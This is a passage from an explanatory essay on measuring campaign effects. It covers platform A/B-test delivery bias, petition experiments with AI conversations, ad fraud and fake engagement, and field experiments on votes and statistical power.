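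The two experiments used different people, so they don't show that the same users clicked more and gave less. Link clicks rose by only 0.034 percentage points, because few people click on anything. Donati and Song accept that hostile comments could still bring a fundraiser more money if enough of the extra visitors donated.

Technology companies' experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, two-week results led to the same decision as two-month results in 95% of cases. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait,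 for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

This is only mildly reassuring for campaigns, because the best proxies were often early measurements of the outcome itself, such as a short-run effect on viewing used to predict the longer-run effect. The experts found these hard to improve on. Using likes to predict votes requires a much stronger assumption. A charity that wants regular donors would probably learn more from counting first donations than from counting shares.

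### Signing without changing one's mind

Two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that survey answers, like clicks, can be a poor guide to action, even though they seem closer to it. The experiments involved 14,779 people, and the conversations with the AI lasted about seven minutes on average. The petitions were on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

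Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation about eight pence more from their study bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to let it keep money they had raised when they could switch that money to another charity.

The low correlations between effects on opinion and effects on signing, 0.05 and 0.18, are weak evidence by themselves because their 95% confidence intervals are wide, about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8 by the usual approximation. In the first experiment, each version of the conversation had only about 430 people, so the standard error of its signing rate was up to 2.4 percentage points, and small real differences between versions would have been hard to detect.

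Noise was less of a problem in the second experiment, where each strategy had about 1,000 people. The effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies using a statistic that would average 7 if all the strategies worked equally well. It came out at 22.4, which implies that about two-thirds of the variation in effects reflected real differences between the strategies. The bigger problem is that the experiment had only eight strategies.

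A simpler comparison in the same data is more convincing because it rests on thousands of people and doesn't depend on a line fitted to eight data points. In the first experiment, prompts that told the AI to give information about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the two kinds of prompt raised signing by 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, some strategies had no statistically significant effect on attitudes, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

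The researchers attribute this to the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. Someone who already wants voting reform can sign a petition for it without changing their mind, so a survey that measures only opinion change would miss them. Counting signatures would also miss an opponent who became less hostile but did not sign.

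It is unclear whether opinion predicts harder actions better than it predicts signing a petition. Participants were earning about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to stay in the conversation, and some may have signed because they could tell what the researchers hoped for. Signing a petition also takes little effort. Conviction might matter more for joining a strike or getting vaccinated, so opinion could be more strongly linked to those actions. A campaign that wants signatures still has good reason to measure signatures rather than opinion.

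### Different adverts, different audiences

Platforms such as Facebook and Google offer split tests, usually called A/B tests, for comparing adverts. The platform randomly assigns each user to one of two adverts. Its delivery system then chooses which of those users see their assigned advert, favouring people who seem likely to respond to it. The two audiences can therefore differ despite the random assignment. Braun and Schwartz (2024) call this divergent delivery in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

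They give the example of a landscaper who tests one advert about beautiful gardens and another about saving water. The platform may show the water advert mainly to nature lovers, who might have responded well to any of the landscaper's adverts. A difference in clicks then reflects both the message and the audience, and it can even point the wrong way, as in this invented case:

| | Advert A | Advert B |
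|---|---|---|
| Click rate among enthusiasts | 10% | 12% |
| Click rate among everyone else | 2% | 3% |
| Enthusiasts as a share of viewers | 80% | 30% |
| Overall click rate | 8.4% | 5.7% |

Advert B does better with both kinds of people, but advert A wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to enthusiasts.

Braun and Schwartz saw divergent delivery in a Facebook test of recruitment adverts for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for adverts about a domestic violence officer that pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of the audience for adverts with a male patrol officer. Placebo adverts didn't solve the problem, because the platform chose audiences for them too. The audience was 57.0% female for a placebo about school attendance and 50.8% female for one about a police athletic league.

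A five-point difference in gender would be easy to correct for, but two audiences with the same age and gender could still differ in their politics or interests, because delivery systems use far more information than advertisers can see. A holdout group for each advert gives a sound estimate of that advert's effect on its own audience. But the two audiences may still differ, so a difference between the estimates could reflect the audiences as well as the messages.

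In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by comparing users on 86 traits, using data from Meta, Facebook's owner. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences were that large, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 "Lift" tests, which withhold adverts from a random group of users.

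Some of the imbalance in A/B tests arose because advertisers chose different audiences or budgets for the adverts they were comparing. Even among tests with matching settings, 14.4% of differences were large when advertisers asked Meta to find people likely to take an action such as buying, and 5.1% were large when they asked for awareness. Only three tests met the strictest conditions, which included using single-image adverts and showing them about once per person, and none of their differences was large. In 17 more such tests, large differences appeared only in the numerical profile that Meta uses to target adverts, in about 3% of the comparisons on that profile.

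Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and outsiders can't repeat most of these checks because advertisers see little beyond age and gender. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that no setting guarantees balance. Donati and Song took similar precautions in their Facebook experiment, with equal budgets, simultaneous launches and a limit of one showing per person. They also kept the adverts running until they had reached nearly everyone in each area, which left the delivery system little control over who saw them.

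Meta's researchers describe divergent delivery as intentional, and it does suit some purposes. A campaign that will keep running its adverts on Facebook may want to know which combination of advert and audience produces more clicks. But the result misleads a campaign that plans to put the winning message on leaflets, or that wants to know which argument is more persuasive. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) finds that marketing researchers keep misdescribing these tests.

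Opinion polls inside a social media feed can reflect who saw and answered them rather than a change in anyone's views. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* used adverts to show people videos and then poll them. It reports that Meta did not appear to distribute the adverts at random, and it could not rule out that the people who answered the poll after a video had held different views all along.

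### When the click is the goal

Some adverts ask supporters for a response, such as money, an email address or a few hours of volunteering. A campaign can measure their success directly by counting what it receives. Barrett and McGregor (2025), in *No Better Than Soup?*, call these purposes instrumental and argue that studies of online adverts have paid too much attention to persuasion. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports the split for presidential adverts on Facebook in the last six weeks of the 2020 American election as 46% seeking donations, 26% trying to persuade and 17% collecting information about users.

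Counting donations made through an advert still doesn't measure how many the advert caused, because a loyal supporter might otherwise have given through an email. Allcott and colleagues removed all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for those six weeks. They found no detectable effect on campaign contributions in official records. The 95% confidence interval for the adverts' effect ran from a decrease of 78 cents per person to an increase of $2.50.

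This doesn't show that the adverts lost money. Online adverts are so cheap that $2.50 per person could have made them profitable, according to a summary of the study for the Cato Institute. Perhaps few people gave through the adverts, or the people who did would have given anyway, or the effect was too small to detect. The campaigns' records of donations made through adverts can show only whether few people gave that way. To find out how many would have given anyway, a fundraiser has to withhold adverts from a random group and compare the two groups' total donations, including those not made through the adverts.

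## Checking that the audience is real

A click or view also doesn't help a campaign if it didn't come from an interested person. The advertising industry calls this invalid traffic. The term covers fraud, accidental taps on a phone, and visits from harmless bots, such as the programs search engines use to read web pages. Knowing who gains from a fake audience helps an evaluator decide which numbers to distrust.

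| Problem | Who gains | What it inflates | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Their sellers, and causes that want to look popular | Comments, shares, apparent support | Clusters of accounts that follow one another and promote unrelated things |
| Bought likes and followers | Influencers and contractors whose fee depends on their audience | Followers, likes, views | Sudden jumps, and falls when a platform deletes accounts |
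| Click fraud | Websites, apps and advertising networks that earn money per click, view or installation | Clicks, reach, installations | Visits from data centres, more clicks than an app has users |
| Paid or inattentive viewers | Click farms, and websites that earn money from adverts nobody watches | Views, viewing time | Real devices, but hardly any action afterwards |

These problems overlap, because automated accounts deliver many of the likes that people buy. People also sell whole accounts along with their followers, so an influencer's audience may have signed up for somebody else's posts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that accounts for sale had a median of more than 7,000 followers.

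Inattentive viewers are hard to detect because they are real people. Adalytics' 2023 audit, *Did Google mislead advertisers about TrueView skippable in-stream ads*, found that one infrastructure brand had spent only about 16% of its skippable video advert budget on YouTube. Most of the money went to outside websites and apps, most of which ran the adverts muted, on autoplay or out of sight.

### What a real click costs

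Suppose a campaign buys 1,000 clicks at $0.50 each and 40% of them are fake. It has paid $500 for 600 real clicks, or about $0.83 each.

Fake visitors also dilute the measured effect. If only 600 of the 1,000 visitors the campaign counted are real, and its page makes those 600 people 5 percentage points more likely to donate, the campaign gains 30 donors. Averaged over all 1,000 visitors, the effect is only 3 points. A contractor who multiplied the 5-point effect from a message test by 1,000 visitors would claim 50 new donors. An experiment on this traffic would also need about 2.8 times as many visitors to detect the smaller effect as it would if every visitor were real.

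The damage grows when software decides where to buy. Suppose the 1,000 clicks came equally from a news site, which charges $0.70 per click and has 10% fakes, and an app network, which charges $0.30 and has 70% fakes. A real click costs $0.78 on the news site and $1.00 on the network. But software that looks for the cheapest clicks sees only $0.70 and $0.30, and moves money to the network:

| | Before | After |
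|---|---|---|
| Spent on the news site | $350 | $140 |
| Spent on the app network | $150 | $360 |
| Clicks counted | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Real clicks | 600 | 540 |
| Cost per counted click | $0.50 | $0.36 |
| Cost per real click | $0.83 | $0.93 |

The campaign's report shows 40% more clicks for the same money, while the number of real visitors has fallen by a tenth.

*I spent $220 on Google app ads* (Abe, 2026) describes a similar problem with ads for a small puzzle app. Abe, the developer, set Google's ad system to aim for installations and then removed a target price. The system spent CA$80 in a day, double the daily budget, and reported 21 installations. Twenty came from phones running an old version of the app that the app store no longer offered. Each had opened the app once and spent no time on any screen. Over two weeks, Google billed Abe for 56 installations, of which 33 fitted that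 pattern and only 13 came from real people in the right places. Abe therefore paid about $4 per installation, or about $17 per real person in the right places.

EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* describes the same feedback on a larger scale, with one automated buying platform reaching a fraud rate of 90%. That figure is an extreme case and comes from Anura, which sells fraud detection. Spider Labs, another seller, reports that 71% of the fraud losses it found on websites built only to carry adverts came through AI-optimised channels (*Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses*, 2026). This would show that the software favours fraud only if those channels handled much less than 71% of the spending.

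### Buying a crowd

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tests platforms' defences by buying fake engagement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test. In autumn 2025, the researchers put 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and paid about €250 for reactions to them. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which cost on average about a quarter of a cent each. The reactions came from 30,011 fake accounts.

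Five weeks later the platforms had deleted an average of 50.4% of these accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, and the rates ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte and 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of those reported.

Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes. After four weeks, about 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte remained, along with 43% on X, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. An evaluator who checks an old post may therefore see a high engagement count but find few of the accounts that produced it.

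In a separate test, the researchers spent about €130 on adverts launched from fake accounts, which brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then bought comments for the adverts. Instagram showed more than three times as many as they had ordered, and TikTok showed none. Because the platforms distributed the adverts, many of the viewers were presumably real even though the comments were fake. Donati and Song's experiments found that comments change how people click and donate, so bought comments might affect real behaviour as well as inflate the comment count.

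Researchers can also track the price of fake accounts. Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, and dealers sell access to phone numbers that can receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

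List prices understate the cost of an account that works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large dealer's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the same list price, a working account would cost over four times as much from the first dealer.

The index may also reflect political campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A plausible explanation is that users of the two messaging apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so a foreign campaign needs local numbers, whereas on Facebook it can use accounts from anywhere. But prices also rise when supply shrinks, and they don't measure how many accounts a campaign bought or whether those accounts changed anyone's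 mind.

### Bots in the audience figures

Some click fraud has ended in prison sentences. Between 2014 and 2016 Aleksandr Zhukov ran a supposed advertising network that charged for showing video adverts on real publishers' websites. Instead, more than 2,000 rented servers loaded the adverts on blank pages and imitated people watching them. The scheme, known as Methbot, used more than 765,000 internet addresses and the names of over 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. Its victims paid more than $7 million for adverts no one saw, and a federal judge sentenced Zhukov to ten years, according to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2021).

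Methbot disguised its servers, but the industry's filters also seem to miss bots that openly identify themselves. In March 2025 Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* examined records from three bots that browse the web for purposes such as research and security. For years, advertising companies had served them adverts for thousands of organisations, including the US Navy and the government's health insurance website. One verification company, Integral Ad Science, labelled 17% of visits from openly declared bots as human, and 77% of visits from undeclared bots.

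The companies dispute what the audit proves. DoubleVerify, another verification company named in it, calls it inaccurate and misleading. The Media Rating Council, an American body that accredits audience measurement, objects that Adalytics looked at bots when the adverts were served, although the industry normally filters them out afterwards. MediaPost reports this criticism, and also that a federal judge has let DoubleVerify's defamation and false advertising claims against Adalytics go ahead.

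An advert served to a bot costs the advertiser nothing if a later filter removes it from the bill. Adalytics says some clients' invoices and records suggested they had paid for adverts served to bots, but *Adalytics*, an AdExchanger news article about the audit, notes that it's unclear whether the affected advertisers in general were billed. The audit therefore provides stronger evidence that filters initially let bots through than that advertisers lost a particular sum. It also can't show what share of all adverts went to bots, because Adalytics started with visits it already knew were automated.

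### Uber's missing installations

An advertiser can also credit a real action to an advert that didn't cause it. Uber paid advertising networks to persuade people to install its app, and suspended the campaign in March 2017. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* (2019) describes the company's later lawsuit against five networks. Uber said in the lawsuit that total installations did not drop substantially after the suspension. Installations it had credited to mobile adverts fell, but those it credited to no advert rose by almost exactly as much.

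Uber's explanation is that the networks falsely reported clicks by people who were going to install the app anyway. Uber credited each installation to the last advert clicked, so a network could claim a real customer by reporting a fake click. According to Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Kevin Frisch, Uber's former head of performance marketing, said the company had switched off about $100 million of its $150 million annual spending and seen basically no change in installations by riders.

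The details of the lawsuit are allegations, and the comparison is only between before and after the cut. If Uber was growing quickly for other reasons, that growth could have hidden some loss. But it could explain the whole result only if new demand arrived at the moment of the cut and in almost the right amount to offset the loss, so false credit is a much more likely explanation.

Real people had installed the app, so a filter that checked only for that could not have found the problem. Simple checks on the clicks did turn up warning signs. One network reported 55,430 clicks a day from a flashlight app that had 54,735 daily users. Another said it had bought most of its adverts through exchanges such as MoPub, but when Uber asked, MoPub knew of no such purchases.

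### From under 1% to 40%

Published estimates of invalid traffic vary widely, partly because companies count different things. Thales, a security company, found that bots made up 53% of online activity in 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Google Will Now Tell You Exactly How Much It’s Crediting You*, but that figure includes activity with no adverts. Digiday's *BADBOX 3.0, the CTV ad fraud scheme* (2026) describes infected television boxes that sent up to 40 billion false requests a day for advertisers to bid on. Most requests never lead to a sale. If advertisers had bought 2% of them, the rate that one auditor has seen in this market, the scheme would have sold up to 800 million adverts a day.

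Definitions of invalid traffic also differ. Lunio, which sells protection against it, counts any click, view or conversion without "genuine intent" as invalid, according to Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026). That could include a person who clicked by mistake. DoubleVerify found that AI bots made 15% of clicks in a set of unprotected campaigns, but acknowledges that some of these bots have no fraudulent purpose.

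The measured fraud rate also depends on whether a company measures traffic before or after filtering. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 0.6% for campaigns that used DoubleVerify's protection in 2025 and 2.8% for those that didn't. Advertisers who pay for protection may also choose better websites, which could explain some of the difference.

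Detection errors can create large differences even when two companies study the same traffic:

**measured rate = true rate × share of fakes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of real visits wrongly flagged**

Suppose 10% of visits are fake. A cautious tool that catches a quarter of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real visits reports that 3.4% of visits are fake. A strict tool that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 15% of real visits reports 22.5%, and most of the visits it flags are real.

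Many visits also can't be classified with confidence. ITWeb's *SA advertisers lose up to R12bn a year to ad fraud* (2026) describes a campaign in which an analytics company confirmed 41% of advert views as fraudulent and 12% as legitimate, leaving 47% undecided. Even if every confirmed label is correct, the fraud rate could be anywhere from 41% to 88%. Excluding the undecided views would give a rate of 77%.

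Measuring invalid traffic involves many choices, which makes the wide range of estimates less surprising. Spider Labs found invalid traffic in 5.58% of 4 billion clicks in the first half of 2026, while Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* reports 20.64% of 105.7 billion advert views. Anura's *New Executive Brief Warns CMOs* (2026) gives between 25% and 28% for 2025 and 40% for June 2026. All three companies sell fraud detection, so they benefit from alarming figures. Their customers may also have more fraud than other advertisers, since those with a fraud problem have the most reason to hire them.

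Estimates of the money lost involve further guesswork. Spider Labs multiplied its 5.58% rate by projected worldwide spending on digital adverts to get $25.3 billion for half a year, which assumes that its sample represents the whole market. Anura's estimate for 2025 was $165 billion and Lunio's was $63 billion. An evaluator would do better to investigate the campaign at hand than to apply any of these rates to it.

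### Filters, audits and holdout groups

Traffic filtering is the easiest check, and large platforms do it automatically. *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026) explains that in November 2026 Google began showing advertisers how much money its filters had saved them before billing and how much it had credited to them afterwards. But Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* points out that these figures cover only what Google detected. A large saving may mean that a campaign attracted a lot of fraud, that the filters worked well, or that the campaign was big. Credits issued after the end of the month don't change the cost figures in the main campaign table, so an evaluator has to look for them in a separate report.

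Filters work best on bots that appear on a list, and they fail when the list is out of date. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy To Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* suggests old tables of internet addresses as one reason for the failures Adalytics found. Filters are also poor at catching people who click for money, and they don't show whether someone who watched an advert would have acted without it.

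An independent audit can test the filters, but the advertiser needs to know what the auditor examined. Google's *Description of Methodology* says that its systems are accredited as following industry standards for counting video views and measuring whether adverts were visible. The accreditation gives some assurance about the counting method, but doesn't certify that a particular campaign's viewers were real or paying attention. An audit of that campaign's raw records is more informative, if the seller will release them.

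The company supplying the records may itself be committing the fraud. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) studied advertising networks whose software, built into other companies' phone apps, triggered ad responses that users had not intended. The researchers used automated decoys to detect this and found it was widespread. App makers and advertisers might therefore have ended up with false figures even if both were honest.

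A holdout group makes much of this investigation unnecessary. Uber could have switched off its adverts in randomly chosen cities and compared total installations there with those in the other cities. False credit would not have affected the comparison, because people who were going to install the app anyway would have done so in both groups. Fake clicks and inattentive viewers would not have added to the total.

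The comparison can't show why a campaign failed, since a weak message to a real audience and a strong message to bots both produce no effect. It also needs enough people or places to detect a small effect, and an outcome that is hard to fake. In Abe's case, if a holdout test had counted installations, all 33 suspicious ones would have looked like an effect of the adverts, because those phones installed the app only while the campaign was paying for it. Counting finished games would have worked better, because the 13 real people finished 92 games between them and none of the 33 phones got past the first screen.

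## Measuring the effect on actual votes

A holdout group can also show whether a campaign won votes. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts some people or places, chosen at random, and leaves the rest alone. People see the leaflet or advert in everyday life, where they can ignore it, and researchers often measure the result days or weeks later. But the ballot is secret, so evaluators can't see how a particular person voted and have to use a substitute measure.

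| Source | What it shows | Smallest unit to randomise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after the contact | How each person claims to have voted, or plans to | A person | Many people don't answer, and some answers are untrue |
| Turnout records | Whether each person voted | A person | They don't show for whom |
| Local results | Real votes, added up | A precinct (the area with its own published count) | Neighbours vote alike, so estimates are noisy |

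*Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) explains that a campaign has to randomise whole precincts or larger areas to measure its effect on real votes. Broadcast television ads have to be randomised across whole media markets, which are larger still, because everyone in a market receives the same stations. The United States has only 210 such markets.

Randomising places costs precision. The usual formula is:

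**effective sample = number of voters / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here m is the number of voters in each place, and ρ is the share of the variation in votes that lies between places. With 100 precincts of 1,000 voters each and a ρ of 0.05, 100,000 voters provide about as much information as 2,000 voters randomised individually. Adjusting for past election results recovers some of the lost precision, as adjusting for earlier answers does in a message test. In a Florida experiment by Coppock and colleagues, past results explained about 84% of the variation in vote share, and adjusting for them cut the standard error by more than half.

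### Forty-nine experiments

Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact has no effect on average in general elections. They base this on 40 earlier field experiments and nine that they ran with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door.

Working America first invited voters by post to take an online survey with dozens of questions on different subjects, so that few would connect it with the canvassing. In most of the studies, canvassers then visited these voters with either a political script or a placebo script that began the same way. Afterwards, Working America surveyed the people in both groups who had answered the door.

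The placebo makes the experiment much cheaper than one like the phone bank study, which had to include people who never picked up. If only a quarter of voters come to the door, including everyone shrinks the measured effect to a quarter of its size, so the experiment needs 16 times as many people as it would if everyone came. With a placebo, researchers can compare only the people who opened the door, so they need four times as many.

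In the earlier experiments on contact during the last two months of a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). By that estimate, a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. With the new studies included, the average effect of phone calls and canvassing was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

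The evidence for an effect near zero is stronger for some kinds of contact than for others. A recalculation of the 0.13 average from the individual results gives about 70% of the weight to one very precise mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. Only two of these experiments tested television, and their estimates could easily have been off by two or three points.

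Kalla and Broockman explain this by suggesting that most voters have heard the main arguments by the autumn and can rely on party labels. Contact seems to work better without those labels. It moved votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns, where people vote on a proposal. The average for primaries, where voters choose between candidates of the same party, was 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4.

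The older explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out can't account for these small effects, because an opponent doesn't know who is in the holdout group and can't respond only to the others. But most of the experiments tested one extra contact from one campaign, so they don't show what would happen if a candidate stopped campaigning altogether. They also predate the AI conversations that led people to sign petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

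### Gains that disappear by November

Contact earlier in the year often changes people's answers, at least for a while. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised the launch date and volume of television advertising across media markets during the opening months of the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, and measured changes in opinion with a tracking poll. According to Kalla and Broockman, the adverts raised support by about five points, but the gain disappeared within a week.

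They compare this with three other campaigns. The figures are effects on vote choice in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
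| Canvassing, Washington state legislature seat | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | Not measured |

Apart from Texas, no single row is strong evidence of fading. In Washington, the estimate fell by 3.9 points, but the standard error of that fall is about 4 points if the errors in the two surveys are independent. Together, the four rows make fading a much more likely explanation than chance.

Some of the fall may still reflect the exaggeration that inflates a winning advert's score in a message test. These campaigns stand out because their first measurements were high, so lower second measurements would be likely even if opinion had not changed. Working America's canvassers had also tested their work on the Ohio Senate race earlier, in June, in a test not shown in the table, and found an effect of only about half a point.

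The measured effect therefore depends heavily on the date of the survey. A contractor who canvassed Ohio in late August and polled voters soon afterwards could honestly have reported a six-point gain, but a survey near election day showed no sign of it.

### Working America changes its lists

Kalla and Broockman found three possible exceptions close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion rights group surveyed voters, then wrote only to those who shared its views, many of whom didn't know that their Republican senator disagreed. The letters moved votes by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. This strategy can reach only people who answer surveys, and it works only when the incumbent's position is unpopular and poorly known.

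The other two exceptions come from Working America in 2016. In North Carolina, its canvassers talked about the presidential and Senate races and left a flyer that blamed the Republican governor for the cost of a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. An early experiment suggested that the flyer won over black voters and put off white ones, so the organisation took many white voters off its lists. In Ohio, it also used an early experiment to choose whom to visit.

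Kalla and Broockman think the new lists probably helped. After the change, they no longer had a random holdout group, so they compared how opinions changed among people canvassers had reached and people canvassers had not reached. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the visits. That assumption is less certain when the campaign has picked people because they seem open to persuasion.

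The gains were also modest. Of the four estimates for the presidential and Senate races in the two states, only the Ohio presidential estimate, 2.75 points, was statistically significant. The four averaged 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. The flyer's estimated effect on the governor's race was 3.7 points before the change of lists and 3.5 afterwards, and neither was clearly different from zero. Avoiding people who react badly is sensible, but these results don't establish that it won more votes.

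### Testing a whole campaign

A test of one leaflet or visit may miss the effect of a whole campaign. A pollster compared it to judging a food's effect on health by giving people a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues tested an entire online campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed them at people whose votes seemed uncertain and who followed politics little or had no degree. Acronym showed about 1.7 million of these people adverts an average of 754 times each, and kept another 288,000 as a control group that it did not target.

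Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among people who got the adverts, with a standard error of 0.12. The adverts appeared to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among people leaning towards Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned to divide people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of them, so they added estimated support for Trump. The finding is therefore only suggestive.

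Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the roughly $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 could not plausibly have decided that year's election by changing turnout. Their experiment is less informative about persuasion, which was Acronym's main aim, because public records show whether people voted but not whom they voted for. The campaign could have won or lost thousands of votes among people who were going to vote anyway, and the data would not show it.

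Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds before the 2020 election, then asked participants how they had voted. The analysis covered about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Some of the Facebook users lost only the adverts aimed at specific lists of people or at users who resembled them. Meta helped run the experiment but could not block the results. Removing all political adverts had no detectable effect on turnout or vote choice on either platform, even though the average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week.

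Parties mostly showed their adverts to their own supporters, who had little reason to change sides. The confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 0.69 points on turnout and about 2.7 votes per 100 people on the margin between Trump and Biden. That is precise for an experiment of this kind, but a change in the margin of that size would decide many elections.

The researchers also ruled out the adverts having won more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, counting a vote switched from an opponent as two. Earlier research estimated that television adverts won about six votes per $1,000, so the online adverts could still have won votes more cheaply than television.

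### Small enough to miss, large enough to win

The Florida experiment by Coppock and colleagues used real votes and shows how much uncertainty can remain after a finding of "no detectable effect". In the last two weeks before the 2018 elections, a Democratic-leaning group spent $60,000 on two videos about guns and showed them on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned 210 ZIP codes to one of the two videos or to a control group. People watched at least three seconds of a video more than 1.1 million times and finished one about 118,000 times.

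The main analysis covered 853 precincts in 154 ZIP codes. The videos changed the Democrats' vote share by an estimated −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.85. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.6 points, so the result does not show that the videos had no effect. An experiment like this would have had only a 21% chance of detecting a true effect of one point.

In the same election, Rick Scott beat Bill Nelson for one of Florida's US Senate seats by 10,033 votes out of about 8.2 million, or 0.12%, according to WLRN's *Nelson Concedes Senate Race, Scott Headed To Washington* (2018). Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 5,017 switches would have reversed the result. That is 0.06% of the vote, about one-fourteenth of the experiment's standard error.

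An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 points would need a standard error about 39 times smaller. That would take about 1,500 times as many ZIP codes, or around 230,000, and the United States has roughly 40,000. Even an experiment on the whole country could miss an effect large enough to decide a race that close.

Combining experiments helps. Each estimate's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error:

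**combined estimate = sum of (estimate / SE²) / sum of (1 / SE²)**

Coppock and colleagues calculate that three earlier experiments on online adverts, none statistically significant by itself, together pointed to an effect of about 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.5. That gives the three a combined weight of 4, compared with 1.4 for the Florida experiment. Combining all four gives an estimate of 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.4.

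If the 0.7-point estimate is right, online adverts cost less than $9 per vote. That seems implausibly low, since it means about 115 net votes per $1,000, almost four times the upper bound implied by Allcott and colleagues' results. Voters may have been easier to influence in 2018 than in a presidential race, or the adverts may have been better. But the combined estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so the true effect could be much smaller.

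### Television on either side of a county line

The evidence for television is stronger, though it comes from past elections rather than experiments. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 American races between 2000 and 2018. It compares neighbouring counties in the same state that receive different television stations. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of the vote in 2012. Indiana gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents can see very different numbers of campaign adverts.

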